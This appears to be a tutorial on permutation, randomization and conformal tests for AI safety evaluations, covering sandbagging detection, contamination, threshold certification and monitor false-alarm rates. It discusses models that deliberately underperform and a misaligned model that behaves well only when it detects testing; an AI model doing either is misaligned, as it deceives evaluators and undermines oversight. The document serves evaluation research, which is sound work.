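# Assumption-free significance tests for claims made in AI safety evaluations

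## What does a significance test tell an evaluator?

A safety evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer, an outside auditor or a government institute gives an AI model to find out what harm it could do and how it behaves. The score depends partly on luck, because other questions on the same subject, or a second run on the same questions, would have given a somewhat different score. A significance test is a procedure for deciding whether luck alone could plausibly explain a result.

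Many textbook tests assume that averages of the data follow a bell curve. Distribution-free tests, loosely called assumption-free, are valid whatever distribution the data follow. Permutation tests reshuffle the observations, randomization tests use the tester's own random assignment, and conformal methods rank a new case among reference cases of known status. "Assumption-free" is a slight overstatement, since each method needs either that random assignment or a symmetry in the data called exchangeability.

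The reasoning behind all of these tests dates from the 1920s and 1930s. Ronald Fisher wanted to measure how strong the evidence against a hypothesis is in one set of data, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule with a known long-run error rate. Modern practice mixes the two approaches, but AI evaluations use little of either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, reports that only 16.0% of them included any statistical testing.

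### One small test, step by step

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is hiding knowledge of dangerous chemistry. She writes 40 pairs of questions, each matching a hazardous question with a harmless one of similar difficulty. The model gets 33 of the harmless questions right and 25 of the hazardous ones. Could luck alone explain this gap of 20 percentage points?

The null hypothesis is the statement an evaluator tries to reject. Here it is that hazard makes no difference, so the model was as likely to miss one question in a pair as the other. In 30 of the pairs, the model got both questions right or both wrong, so those pairs favour neither side. In the other ten it got exactly one right, and in nine of those ten it was the harmless one. If the null hypothesis is true, each of the ten pairs is like a fair coin toss, and the chance of nine or more heads in ten tosses is 11/1,024, or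 about 1.1%.

That number is the p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A valid p-value is guaranteed to satisfy $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ whenever the null is true, for any level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An evaluator who rejects only when $p \le 0.05$ therefore rejects a true null at most 5% of the time, and this probability is the test's false-positive rate. With ten informative pairs the actual rate is below 5%, because eight heads give a p-value of 0.055 and she needs at least nine to reject.

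Power is the probability of rejecting a null that is false. Suppose the model does hold back, so that 80% of the informative pairs go against the hazardous question. With ten such pairs, the test detects this only 38% of the time. With twenty, it rejects the null if at least fifteen go against the hazardous question, and power rises to 80%. The evaluator chooses the false-positive rate, but power depends on the amount of data and on what the model is actually doing.

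The sandbagging audit in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) detected one kind of underperformance much better than another. It flags a run when the model's responses fit the expected pattern badly, with the cutoff set so that 10% of 171 genuine models would be flagged. At that cutoff, it flagged 10 of 11 runs in which the underperformance targeted particular items, but only 2 of 11 in which it was uniform, which is not much higher than the rate for genuine models.

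Even a clear rejection of the null hypothesis does not show what caused the result. In the chemistry example, the model may have refused the hazardous questions, as its developer trained it to, or those questions may have been harder than the ones they were paired with.

### Four claims and their nulls

Evaluators would like to test four kinds of claim in this way. The first is that a model's training data contains an evaluation's questions or answers (contamination), which inflates the score. The second is that a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), which lowers the score. The third concerns a capability threshold, a level of ability or harm at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, and the claim is usually that a model stays below it. The fourth concerns whether the model that customers use is the one that evaluators tested.

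| Question | Null hypothesis | What a false positive would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on the benchmark? | The model never saw the benchmark | A false accusation: an honest score looks tainted |
| Is the model sandbagging? | The model is not holding back on this evaluation | A false accusation: a genuine weakness looks like deceit |
| Is the capability or harm rate below the threshold? | It is at or above the threshold | A false certificate of safety |
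| Is the deployed model the tested one? | Both models produce outputs with the same distribution | A false alarm: an unchanged model looks swapped |

Evaluators can easily accuse a model falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary open-weight models yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave falsely incriminating answers to 3 of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on 6 of 11.

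The third row of the table deliberately reverses the direction of the others. A significance test limits the probability of only one error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, so the null should be chosen to make that the more harmful error. An accusation should therefore be tested against a null of innocence, while a safety certificate should be issued only if the data are strong enough to reject a null of danger.

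The choice of null hypothesis makes a large difference in practice. Suppose the threshold is one harmful response per 100 prompts and a model is exactly at it. An evaluation with 20 prompts will find no harmful response 82% of the time. If the null is "the model is safe", the evaluator then fails to reject it, and a careless reader would call that a pass. An evaluation with ten prompts would pass even more often. If the null is correctly set as "the model is unsafe", the same 20 clean responses give a p-value of 0.82, so the evaluator cannot certify the model as safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the number of clean prompts needed at 299. Kaur uses $H_0$, the usual symbol for a null, for acceptable risk, so it is worth checking which hypothesis $H_0$ denotes in a given paper.

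*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "marginal" claim as one that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor. A non-significant result from a test whose null is "no difference" cannot support that claim. The proper method is an equivalence test, which Patra and Jha (2026) describe in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*. The evaluator decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, takes "the difference is at least that large" as the null, and tries to reject it. If a regulator wants positive assurance that two models match, the test in the table's last row needs its null reversed in the same way.

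Failing to reject the null is weak evidence that it is true, because many other things can produce the same result. The ten-pair chemistry test, for example, would miss real sandbagging 62% of the time. A non-significant result does give some information when the evaluator knows how likely the test was to catch the problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example that starts with even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned AI would misbehave on any given input with a fixed 1% probability. A long enough run of passed tests then brings the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this the naive safety case because it depends on the assumption of a fixed 1%. A misaligned model that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, would pass every time, so the passes would give no evidence of alignment.

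### Why the usual formulas are doubtful here

The standard method, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language models, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Many safety evaluations have few observations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point to MLE-bench, which has 75 competitions, AIME, which has 15 problems, and categories of FrontierMath with fewer than three problems.

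The problem is worse when each question is scored 0 or 1. For a proportion $\hat\theta$ correct out of $N$, the formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly therefore gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known to be exactly 100%. In simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. A test based on the same formula rejects the null value exactly when the interval excludes it, so the test has the same error.

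Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a more difficult range of simulated data, including skewed scores with many zeros. On these data, the 95% t-interval, a closely related method, contained the true value of a 0/1 score 72% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. For graded scores, coverage fell to 38% in the worst scenario. Coverage for 0/1 scores was higher on samples drawn from real benchmark results, at 86% with 15 items and 95% with 100.

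In the same simulations, the textbook paired t-test held up well when comparing two models on the same items. Its false positive rate averaged 2.8% on 0/1 scores and just under 5% on graded ones. The rate reached 8% to 10% in the worst conditions, though each was simulated only 300 times and some of that is noise. The test probably holds up because subtracting matched scores cancels much of the skew. On 0/1 scores, the permutation test had a lower false positive rate, 1.0%, but also less power, 28% against the t-test's 37%.

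The familiar tests only sometimes fail, but evaluators have reason to use distribution-free methods because nobody can tell from a small, oddly shaped dataset whether the familiar tests fail on it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which compares a model with an altered version of itself, uses a permutation test for graded scores because the test's error guarantee holds at any sample size, with no approximation to check.

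### Exchangeability

The test assumes that the observations are exchangeable, rather than that they follow a bell curve. Observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$, the list $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ has the same joint distribution as the original list. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains this with tiles in a bag. Someone writes the observed values on tiles, say 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, puts them in a bag, shakes it, and hands it to a friend who never saw the original order. If the observations were exchangeable, the friend has no reason to favour any of the 30 distinguishable arrangements over another.

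Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and tosses it twice. The tosses are dependent, because a head on the first makes it more likely that the coin favors heads, and so that the second is also a head. They are still exchangeable, because swapping them doesn't change the probabilities. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09.

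*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes, however, that identical distributions are not enough to justify a test that shuffles the data. For example, a model might answer each of three reading questions correctly half the time. The first two concern the same passage, and the model gets both right if it understands the passage and both wrong if it doesn't. The third concerns another passage. The sequence right, right, wrong then has probability 1/4, but right, wrong, right is impossible. A test that shuffled these answers would compare the real data with sequences the model could not have produced.

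Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, treat a permutation test as a test of exchangeability, and prove that reshuffling gives a valid p-value whenever the data are exchangeable. A small p-value then means that exchangeability has probably failed. This may be because the model is sandbagging or because two questions shared a passage.

### What a p-value is not

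The p-value of 1.1% in the chemistry example is a probability of data given a hypothesis, whereas the reader wants the probability of the hypothesis given the data. It therefore does not mean that there is a 1.1% chance that the model is innocent. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that people in every group confused these two probabilities, including people who teach statistics.

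A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If 1,100 of 10,000 pairs of questions favoured the harmless question and 900 favoured the hazardous one, the gap would be two percentage points and the p-value about four in a million. The small example had a gap of 20 points, but its p-value was thousands of times larger. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, warns against both misreadings.

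Getting from the test to the probability of guilt takes one more number, the base rate, meaning the share of models that sandbag in the first place. Suppose it is 1 in 100, and that the test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.80 \times 0.01} \approx 0.86.$$

If 100 of 10,000 models are sandbaggers, the test catches 80 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest models, so 495 of the 575 flagged models are honest. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, worked out the same figures for dementia screening. The share of flagged models that are honest would fall to 36% if one model in ten sandbagged, and to about 6% if one in two did.

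The 86% is an average over everything the test flags, and a result that is only just significant is weaker evidence than the average. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) calculates that a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds of a real effect by about three. If those odds were 1 to 99 before the test, the accused model still has a 97% chance of being honest. A p-value of 0.001 in a well-powered test multiplies the odds by almost 100, which makes them roughly even.

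A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Running the 575 flagged models through another test with the same error rates would then leave about 25 honest models and 64 sandbaggers flagged, reducing the share of false accusations to 28%. But independence is hard to achieve. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), distractor behaviours in harmless models caused false positives in more than one detection method, and a quirk that causes a false positive in one test may well cause one in another.

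Base rates can also work in the evaluator's favour. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models submitted for a safety certificate are above the danger threshold, and that the certifying test has the same 5% false positive rate and 80% power. On average, it certifies 72 of the 90 models below the threshold and 0.5 of the 10 above it, so fewer than 1% of certificates are wrong. If 90 of the 100 models were above the threshold, 36% of certificates would be wrong. Nobody yet knows the true proportion of models that sandbag or the true proportion that have dangerous capabilities.

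## How do permutation and randomization tests guarantee a false-positive rate?

A permutation test compares the observed result with the results from other arrangements of the same data. If the null hypothesis makes every arrangement equally likely, the false-positive rate is at most the fraction of arrangements whose results count as extreme.

Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking task four times on a model's old version and four times on its new one. The old version scores 48, 52, 55 and 58, and the new one scores 61, 66, 70 and 73, so the new version's average is 14.25 points higher. Her null hypothesis is that the two versions behave identically. If that is true, and the runs don't affect one another, the eight scores are exchangeable, so any four of them were equally likely to be the ones labeled "new".

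There are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to put that label on four of the eight scores. The evaluator recomputes the difference between the averages for each labelling. Only the actual labelling gives a difference as large as 14.25 points, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%. If the scores of 58 and 61 had been swapped between the groups, the difference would have been 12.75 points. Two labellings would have given a difference at least that large, so the p-value would have been 2/70.

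### Why counting is enough

Let $M$ be the number of arrangements and $T$ the statistic, here the difference between the averages. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which $T$ is at least as large as its observed value.

Imagine all $M$ values of $T$ in a ranked list. The list is the same whichever arrangement the evaluator happened to observe, because reshuffling a reshuffled dataset leads back to the same 70 labellings. If the null is true, each arrangement was equally likely to be the one she observed, so the observed value is equally likely to hold any rank in the list. A p-value of $\alpha$ or less requires that at most $\alpha M$ values in the list, counting the observed one, are as large as the observed value. At most $\lfloor \alpha M \rfloor$ of the ranks meet that requirement (the brackets mean rounding down), and therefore

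$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{\lfloor \alpha M \rfloor}{M} \le \alpha.$$

With 70 labellings and a 5% level, $\alpha M$ is 3.5, so the evaluator rejects only when her result ranks in the top three. Her false-positive rate is therefore 3/70, or 4.3%. Ties can only lower this rate, because tied values all count as equally extreme, which raises the p-value. She could reach exactly 5% by tossing a coin whenever her result ranks fourth, but a verdict that depends on a coin toss would be hard to defend.

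*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) presents the general version of this proof, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1952. Conformal methods use much the same argument to rank one new case among reference cases.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the data or on the choice of $T$, so a badly chosen statistic reduces power but does not change the false-positive rate. Ritzwoller and colleagues give an example from basketball. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues tested whether players shoot better after a streak of hits than after a streak of misses. They applied a standard t-test to the difference between the two success rates and found no effect. Miller and Sanjurjo pointed out in 2018 that this difference averages less than zero even for a player whose shots are independent. A similar bias appears in three tosses of a fair coin, where the share of heads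 among tosses that follow a head averages 5/12 and not 1/2. A permutation test needs no correction for this, because every reshuffled sequence of shots has the same bias. The permutation test gave one player a p-value of 0.0008, but that player supplied all the evidence, and the remaining data were too few to reject the null.

The observations don't have to be numbers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) apply a permutation test to text to check whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They collect several answers to each version of the prompt. Their statistic compares how similar the original answers are to one another with how similar they are to the new answers. They then shuffle the answers and recompute the similarities. Shuffling the similarity scores directly would be a mistake because each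 answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not exchangeable. The test can miss real changes because it detects only differences that the similarity measure picks up.

### Flipping signs

Evaluators often have paired data, such as results on the same tasks with and without a tool. The test can then swap labels only within a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's difference. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ arrangements. The null hypothesis of this sign-flip test is that each difference is symmetric around zero, meaning it was as likely to be $+d$ as $-d$.

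Suppose the tool raises the score on all six tasks, by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. Only one of the 64 arrangements has a sum this large, so the p-value is 1/64, or about 1.6%. If the 1-point difference had gone the other way, the p-value would be 2/64. If the 6-point difference had gone the other way instead, it would be 14/64, or about 22%. The coin-toss test of the chemistry questions was also a sign-flip test, but it counted every informative pair equally, so it would give 7/64 in both of these cases.

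The evaluator can calculate the smallest possible p-value before running anything. With four pairs it is 1/16, or 6.25%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With five pairs it is 1/32, or about 3.1%, which is low enough. If she would have been equally interested in a fall in the scores, she has to double these figures, and then she needs at least six pairs.

### When there are too many arrangements

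Two groups of 20 scores have almost 138 billion labellings. An evaluator who can't go through them all draws $m$ shuffles at random, counts the number $b$ that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{m + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement. If the null is true, the observed arrangement is equally likely to hold any rank among the $m+1$ arrangements made up of itself and the $m$ shuffles, so the earlier proof applies with $m+1$ in place of $M$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes this correction as adding the unshuffled data to the list of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, which is 1% for 99 shuffles and 0.1% for 999.

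*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that using $b/m$ instead breaks the guarantee, even though $b/m$ is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many shuffles would give. For a continuous statistic, the true false-positive rate becomes $(\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(m+1)$. At a nominal 5% level, that is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100.

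The error grows in relative terms as the significance level gets stricter, because the true false-positive rate never falls below $1/(m+1)$. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for the number of tests.

With the added 1, using few shuffles only reduces power. Using more shuffles can't make up for a small dataset. If the evaluator with eight scores drew a million shuffles, about one in 70 would reproduce the actual labelling, so her p-value would stay close to 1/70.

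### Random assignment

So far the evaluator has assumed that the arrangements are equally likely. Suppose she ran the old version in January and the new one in June, and the provider changed its server settings in between. The scores would then not be exchangeable, even if the two versions were identical. She doesn't need the assumption when she randomly assigns treatments to runs.

Ronald Fisher's tea experiment is the classic example. A colleague said she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, presented them in random order and asked her to pick out the four with the milk first. There are 70 possible orders, so someone who cannot tell the difference has a 1/70 chance of getting all four right. The chance of getting at least three right is 17/70, or 24%, so three correct picks would have been little evidence that she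 could tell.

*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) points out that Fisher's tea-tasting experiment is a randomization test, although statisticians often cite it as the first permutation test. The proof holds the colleague's answers fixed and uses only the randomness of the order, so her answers need no probability model. Even if she always favoured the same pattern, the chance of Fisher's random order matching it would be only 1 in 70. The paper contrasts this with Fisher's thought experiment comparing the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nobody assigns nationality at random, so that is a permutation test, and its validity depends on how the men were sampled.

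An AI evaluator might take eight tasks and add a sentence to four of them, chosen at random, telling the model that it is being tested. Under the null hypothesis, the sentence has no effect on the model's behavior. The tasks can differ greatly in difficulty and the outputs can depend on one another, because neither affects which four tasks the evaluator chose. The tasks don't have to be a random sample either, as Edwin Pitman observed in 1937, but the conclusion then applies only to those eight tasks, and extending it to others requires a further argument.

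The evaluator has to reshuffle in the same way she randomized. If she picked four of the eight tasks at random, she compares her result with those from all 70 possible choices. If she randomized easy and hard tasks separately, she reshuffles within each group. If she tossed a coin within each pair, she flips the signs of the pairs' differences. She no longer has to assume that these differences are symmetric, because the coin toss makes them symmetric under the null.

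A randomization test also works with an unusual set of arrangements, provided that the tester actually drew the assignment from that set. Fisher could have ruled out one of the 70 orders in advance and compared the result with the remaining 69. A permutation test can't use just any set, because its proof requires the list of values to be the same from every starting arrangement. Some researchers have used only "balanced" reshuffles, which move exactly half of each group into the other (there are 36 of these with four scores in each group). Balanced reshuffles mix the groups as evenly as possible, so they tend to produce small differences, which makes the real difference look extreme. According to Hemerik and Goeman, such a test usually has far too many false positives.

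They also show that enlarging the set of possible assignments can increase power. If the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each of eight subjects, there are 256 possible assignments and the p-value can fall to 1/256. In their simulation, which left out the two assignments that put everyone in one group, this design had 70% power at the 1% level. The usual four-against-four design had none, because its p-value cannot go below 1/70. At the 5% level the usual design was slightly better, with 97% power against 93%.

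### "No difference of any kind"

All these tests use a sharp, or strong, null hypothesis, which is that the treatment or change of version makes no difference of any kind. Evaluators usually want to know something narrower, such as whether the average has changed, and the guarantee does not cover that question.

Suppose an update raises a model's score by 1 point on 90% of tasks and lowers it by 9 points on the other 10%, so the average change is zero. An evaluator who tests six randomly chosen tasks will see all six scores rise 53% of the time, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, and a one-sided sign-flip test will then give a p-value of 1/64. She would be right to say that the update changed something, but if she concludes that it raised the average score, her false-positive rate is 53%. As she tests more tasks, this rate approaches the test's nominal level, provided that the score differences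 have finite variance.

With two separate groups, more data may not help. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, derive the size of the problem for large samples. Let the first group have $m$ scores with variance $\sigma_P^2$ and the second $n$ scores with variance $\sigma_Q^2$, and let the true averages be equal. The left-hand side below is the real variance of the difference between the sample averages, and the right-hand side is its variance under reshuffling:

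$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{m}.$$

Reshuffling in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size instead of its own. The sum of the two terms is the same either way if the groups are equally large or equally variable.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 scores with a variance of 9 from a new model and 80 scores with a variance of 1 from an old one, and the models' true averages are equal. The difference between the sample averages has a variance of about 0.46, but reshuffling the scores gives about 0.16. A test at the 5% level then rejects about 25% of the time. If the larger group had the higher variance instead, the test would reject only about 0.1% of the time, and it would miss many real differences. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the error rate of a two-sided test can come arbitrarily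 close to 100%. They also warn that a test can reject in the wrong direction. If the new model here were very slightly worse than the old one, the test would still reject about 25% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases the evaluator would report an improvement.

The repair is to divide the difference by an estimate of its own standard error, both for the real data and for every reshuffle:

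$$S = \frac{\bar X - \bar Y}{\sqrt{S_X^2/m + S_Y^2/n}},$$

where $S_X^2$ and $S_Y^2$ are the sample variances. Statisticians call this studentizing. In large samples, $S$ has the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the two variances are, so the reshuffled values match the real one. The test stays exact when the two distributions are identical, and Chung and Romano show that its error rate approaches the nominal level when only the averages are equal.

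Studentizing may need large samples to bring the false-positive rate close to its nominal level. In simulations of one-sided tests at the 5% level, the two groups came from normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 401 observations in each group, the ordinary permutation test of the medians rejected 22.5% of the time and the studentized one 5.3%. With groups of 13 and 21, the rates were 15.2% and 14.6%, so studentizing barely helped. Equal group sizes correct the ordinary test when it compares averages, but not when it compares medians.

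Many evaluations avoid this problem because they score each item 0 or 1. If the scores in each group are independent draws with a single success rate, that rate determines the distribution, so equal averages mean identical distributions. The problem is serious for graded harm scores, completion times and costs.

### Why some questions have no assumption-free test

Studentizing gives only a large-sample guarantee for averages. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no statistic can give a useful exact guarantee for every distribution. If a test of an average keeps its false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most $\alpha$ against every alternative. With $\alpha = 0.05$, such a test detects a real effect no more often than rejecting at random 5% of the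 time would.

The reason is that a rare event can change an average without appearing in the sample. Suppose a model's errors cost $1 per session on average, and an evaluator wants to use 100 sessions to certify that the average is below $10. A second model is identical except that one session in 100,000 costs $10 million. Its average cost is over $100 per session, yet 99.9% of samples of 100 sessions contain no such session. A test that certifies the first model 80% of the time must therefore certify the second at least 79.9% of the time. Making the disaster rarer and more expensive can bring these two probabilities arbitrarily close together. A test with at most a 5% chance of certifying any dangerous model therefore has at most a 5% chance of certifying the safe one.

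Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) explains that if a method always produces a finite interval for the mean, then for some distributions its intervals will almost always miss the true value.

This is consistent with Chung and Romano's result. For any given pair of distributions, the studentized test is accurate once the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is enough for every pair. The same is true of the sign-flip test. With 1,000 tasks, it would work well for the update that gains 1 point or loses 9. But an update that gains 1 point on 9,999 tasks in 10,000 and loses 9,999 points on the remaining one would still show a gain on all 1,000 about 90% of the time.

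A known limit on the data removes the obstacle. If no session can cost more than $1,000, a disaster that happens once in 100,000 sessions adds at most one cent to the average. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), a limit on one side is enough. The tester needs a known minimum to show that an average is above some value and, by the same reasoning, a known maximum to show that it is below some value. Scores between 0 and 1 have both. The ordinary permutation test has power without any such limit because its null hypothesis is much narrower. Under that null, the two distributions are identical, so neither can contain a disaster that the other lacks.

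Limits on the data don't help with every question. Suppose an evaluator has scored 1,000 conversations for how strongly the model appears to suspect a test and how harmful its answers are. The two scores might be related only because task difficulty affects both, so she wants to know whether they are still related among tasks of equal difficulty. Statisticians call this testing conditional independence.

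Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if difficulty is a continuous quantity, no assumption-free test can answer her question. Any test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ for all continuous distributions has power at most $\alpha$ against every alternative. This holds at every sample size, even if all the data lie within known limits. She can test whether suspicion and harm are related at all by shuffling one set of scores against the other. But to adjust for difficulty, she would have to shuffle only among tasks of exactly the same difficulty, and on a continuous scale no two tasks match.

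If difficulty has only a few levels, she can shuffle within each level, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that this is valid. If difficulty is continuous, she has to assume something about how it affects the scores. Shah and Peters propose predicting each score from difficulty with a regression, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough. In *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026) instead assume that the effects are linear and the errors exchangeable. They prove that their test's false-positive rate is at most $2\alpha$, and that the factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. The worst case seems unusual, since in their simulations a nominal 5% test never rejected a true null more than 3% of the time.

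Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable if the tester knows the probability of each value of one variable given the variable she is adjusting for. Random assignment gives her those probabilities, which these adjustments cannot do. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for each conversation to decide whether to include a hint that it is a test. The probability of a hint is then one half at every level of difficulty and of every factor she never measured, such as topic or prompt length. She can get the reference distribution by repeating the coin tosses on a computer, without a regression.

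The experiment measures the effect of a hint, not of whatever suspicion the model already had, so it answers a slightly different question. An evaluator can randomize hints, prompts and the order of runs, but not which benchmarks a developer used in training.

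## How do conformal methods guarantee a false-alarm rate?

A monitor is a program that reads transcripts of a model's conversations and actions and raises an alarm when one looks dishonest or dangerous. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of honest transcripts it flags. Conformal methods limit this rate by comparing each new case with a calibration set of cases whose status is already known. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed these methods from the late 1990s onward.

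### Ranking one new transcript

Suppose an evaluator has 99 transcripts that she knows are honest, and a suspicion score that is higher for transcripts that look more dishonest. The score could come from a second language model or from a deception probe, a simple classifier that reads the evaluated model's internal activations. She scores the 99 transcripts and then a new one, and only two of the 99 score at least as high as the new one.

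Her null hypothesis is that the new transcript is honest and exchangeable with the others. With $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1} = \frac{1+2}{100} = 0.03.$$

This is a permutation test in which the shuffles change only which of the 100 transcripts is labeled "new". If the null is true, the new transcript has at most a 3% chance of ranking in the top three, and so of getting a p-value of 0.03 or less.

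As in other permutation tests, a poor score reduces power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, as long as the evaluator chooses the score before she uses the calibration cases. If she trained the score on the same 99 transcripts, it would probably rate them as less suspicious than a new honest transcript. Split conformal prediction avoids this by using one part of the data for training and the other for calibration.

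The method was originally used to attach a margin of error to predictions. A classifier might label requests as harmless, ambiguous or harmful. For each label, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that it is correct, and keeps the label if the p-value is above 0.05. The resulting set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, point out that a set listing every label would also satisfy this guarantee, so a useful result still depends on a good score.

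### The monitor she actually builds

At the 5% level, the evaluator flags a transcript if at most four of the 99 calibration transcripts score at least as high. This is equivalent to setting a fixed cut-off at the fifth-highest calibration score. Her monitor then has a fixed false-alarm rate, which depends on the 99 transcripts she happened to collect. The guaranteed 5% is an average of that rate over all the calibration sets she could have collected.

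*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the monitor's false-alarm rate. If the scores are independent and continuous, the rate follows a Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) distribution, where $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. Here that is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Her monitor's rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and about a 9% chance of being above 8%. If the rate is 8%, she will get about 80 false alarms in every 1,000 honest transcripts until she recalibrates.

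More calibration cases narrow the spread, and with 999 the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points. The spread relative to the target rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a monitor with a 1% target needs five times as many cases as one with a 5% target for the same relative precision.

She can also set a stricter cut-off by flagging only transcripts that score above the second-highest calibration score. The chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% then falls to 3.9%. The average rate falls to 2%, but the monitor will also miss more dishonest transcripts. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that a guarantee of this kind holds at every significance level at once. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

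The spread matters less if the evaluator learns whether each transcript is honest and adds the honest ones to the calibration set before judging the next. In this online mode, with ties broken at random, each honest transcript has exactly a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier papers had applied a formula for the online mode to fixed calibration sets, where it is approximately right only if the set is large.

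### Topics and user groups

The guarantee also averages over the kinds of transcript the monitor sees, so one kind can have a much higher false-alarm rate than another. If 90% of honest transcripts are about programming and 10% are about medicine, the monitor could flag 2% of the programming transcripts and 32% of the medical ones and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

Groups fixed in advance can each be calibrated separately to fix this. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) describes this as class-conditional or "Mondrian" calibration, where the p-value for a class uses only the calibration cases from that class. Each group then has its own 5% guarantee, although this is still an average over calibration sets. Each group also needs enough calibration cases. A group with ten calibration transcripts can never trigger an alarm at the 5% level, because its smallest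 possible p-value is 1/11.

No distribution-free method can usefully guarantee a false-alarm rate for every possible group. If the evaluator wants a rate of at most 5% at every exact prompt length, she faces the same obstacle as with task difficulty, because no two cases match on a continuous scale. The data therefore cannot rule out that honest transcripts of a given length look just like dishonest ones. A monitor whose guarantee holds even in that case can flag at most 5% of dishonest transcripts of that length. Grouping lengths into a few bands makes a useful guarantee possible, but it covers only the average false-alarm rate within each band.

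### Choosing a setting with a certified error rate

A developer often wants to limit some other error, such as the rate at which an agent takes harmful actions. Conformal risk control sets a cut-off that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level, provided that moving the cut-off in one direction never reduces the loss.

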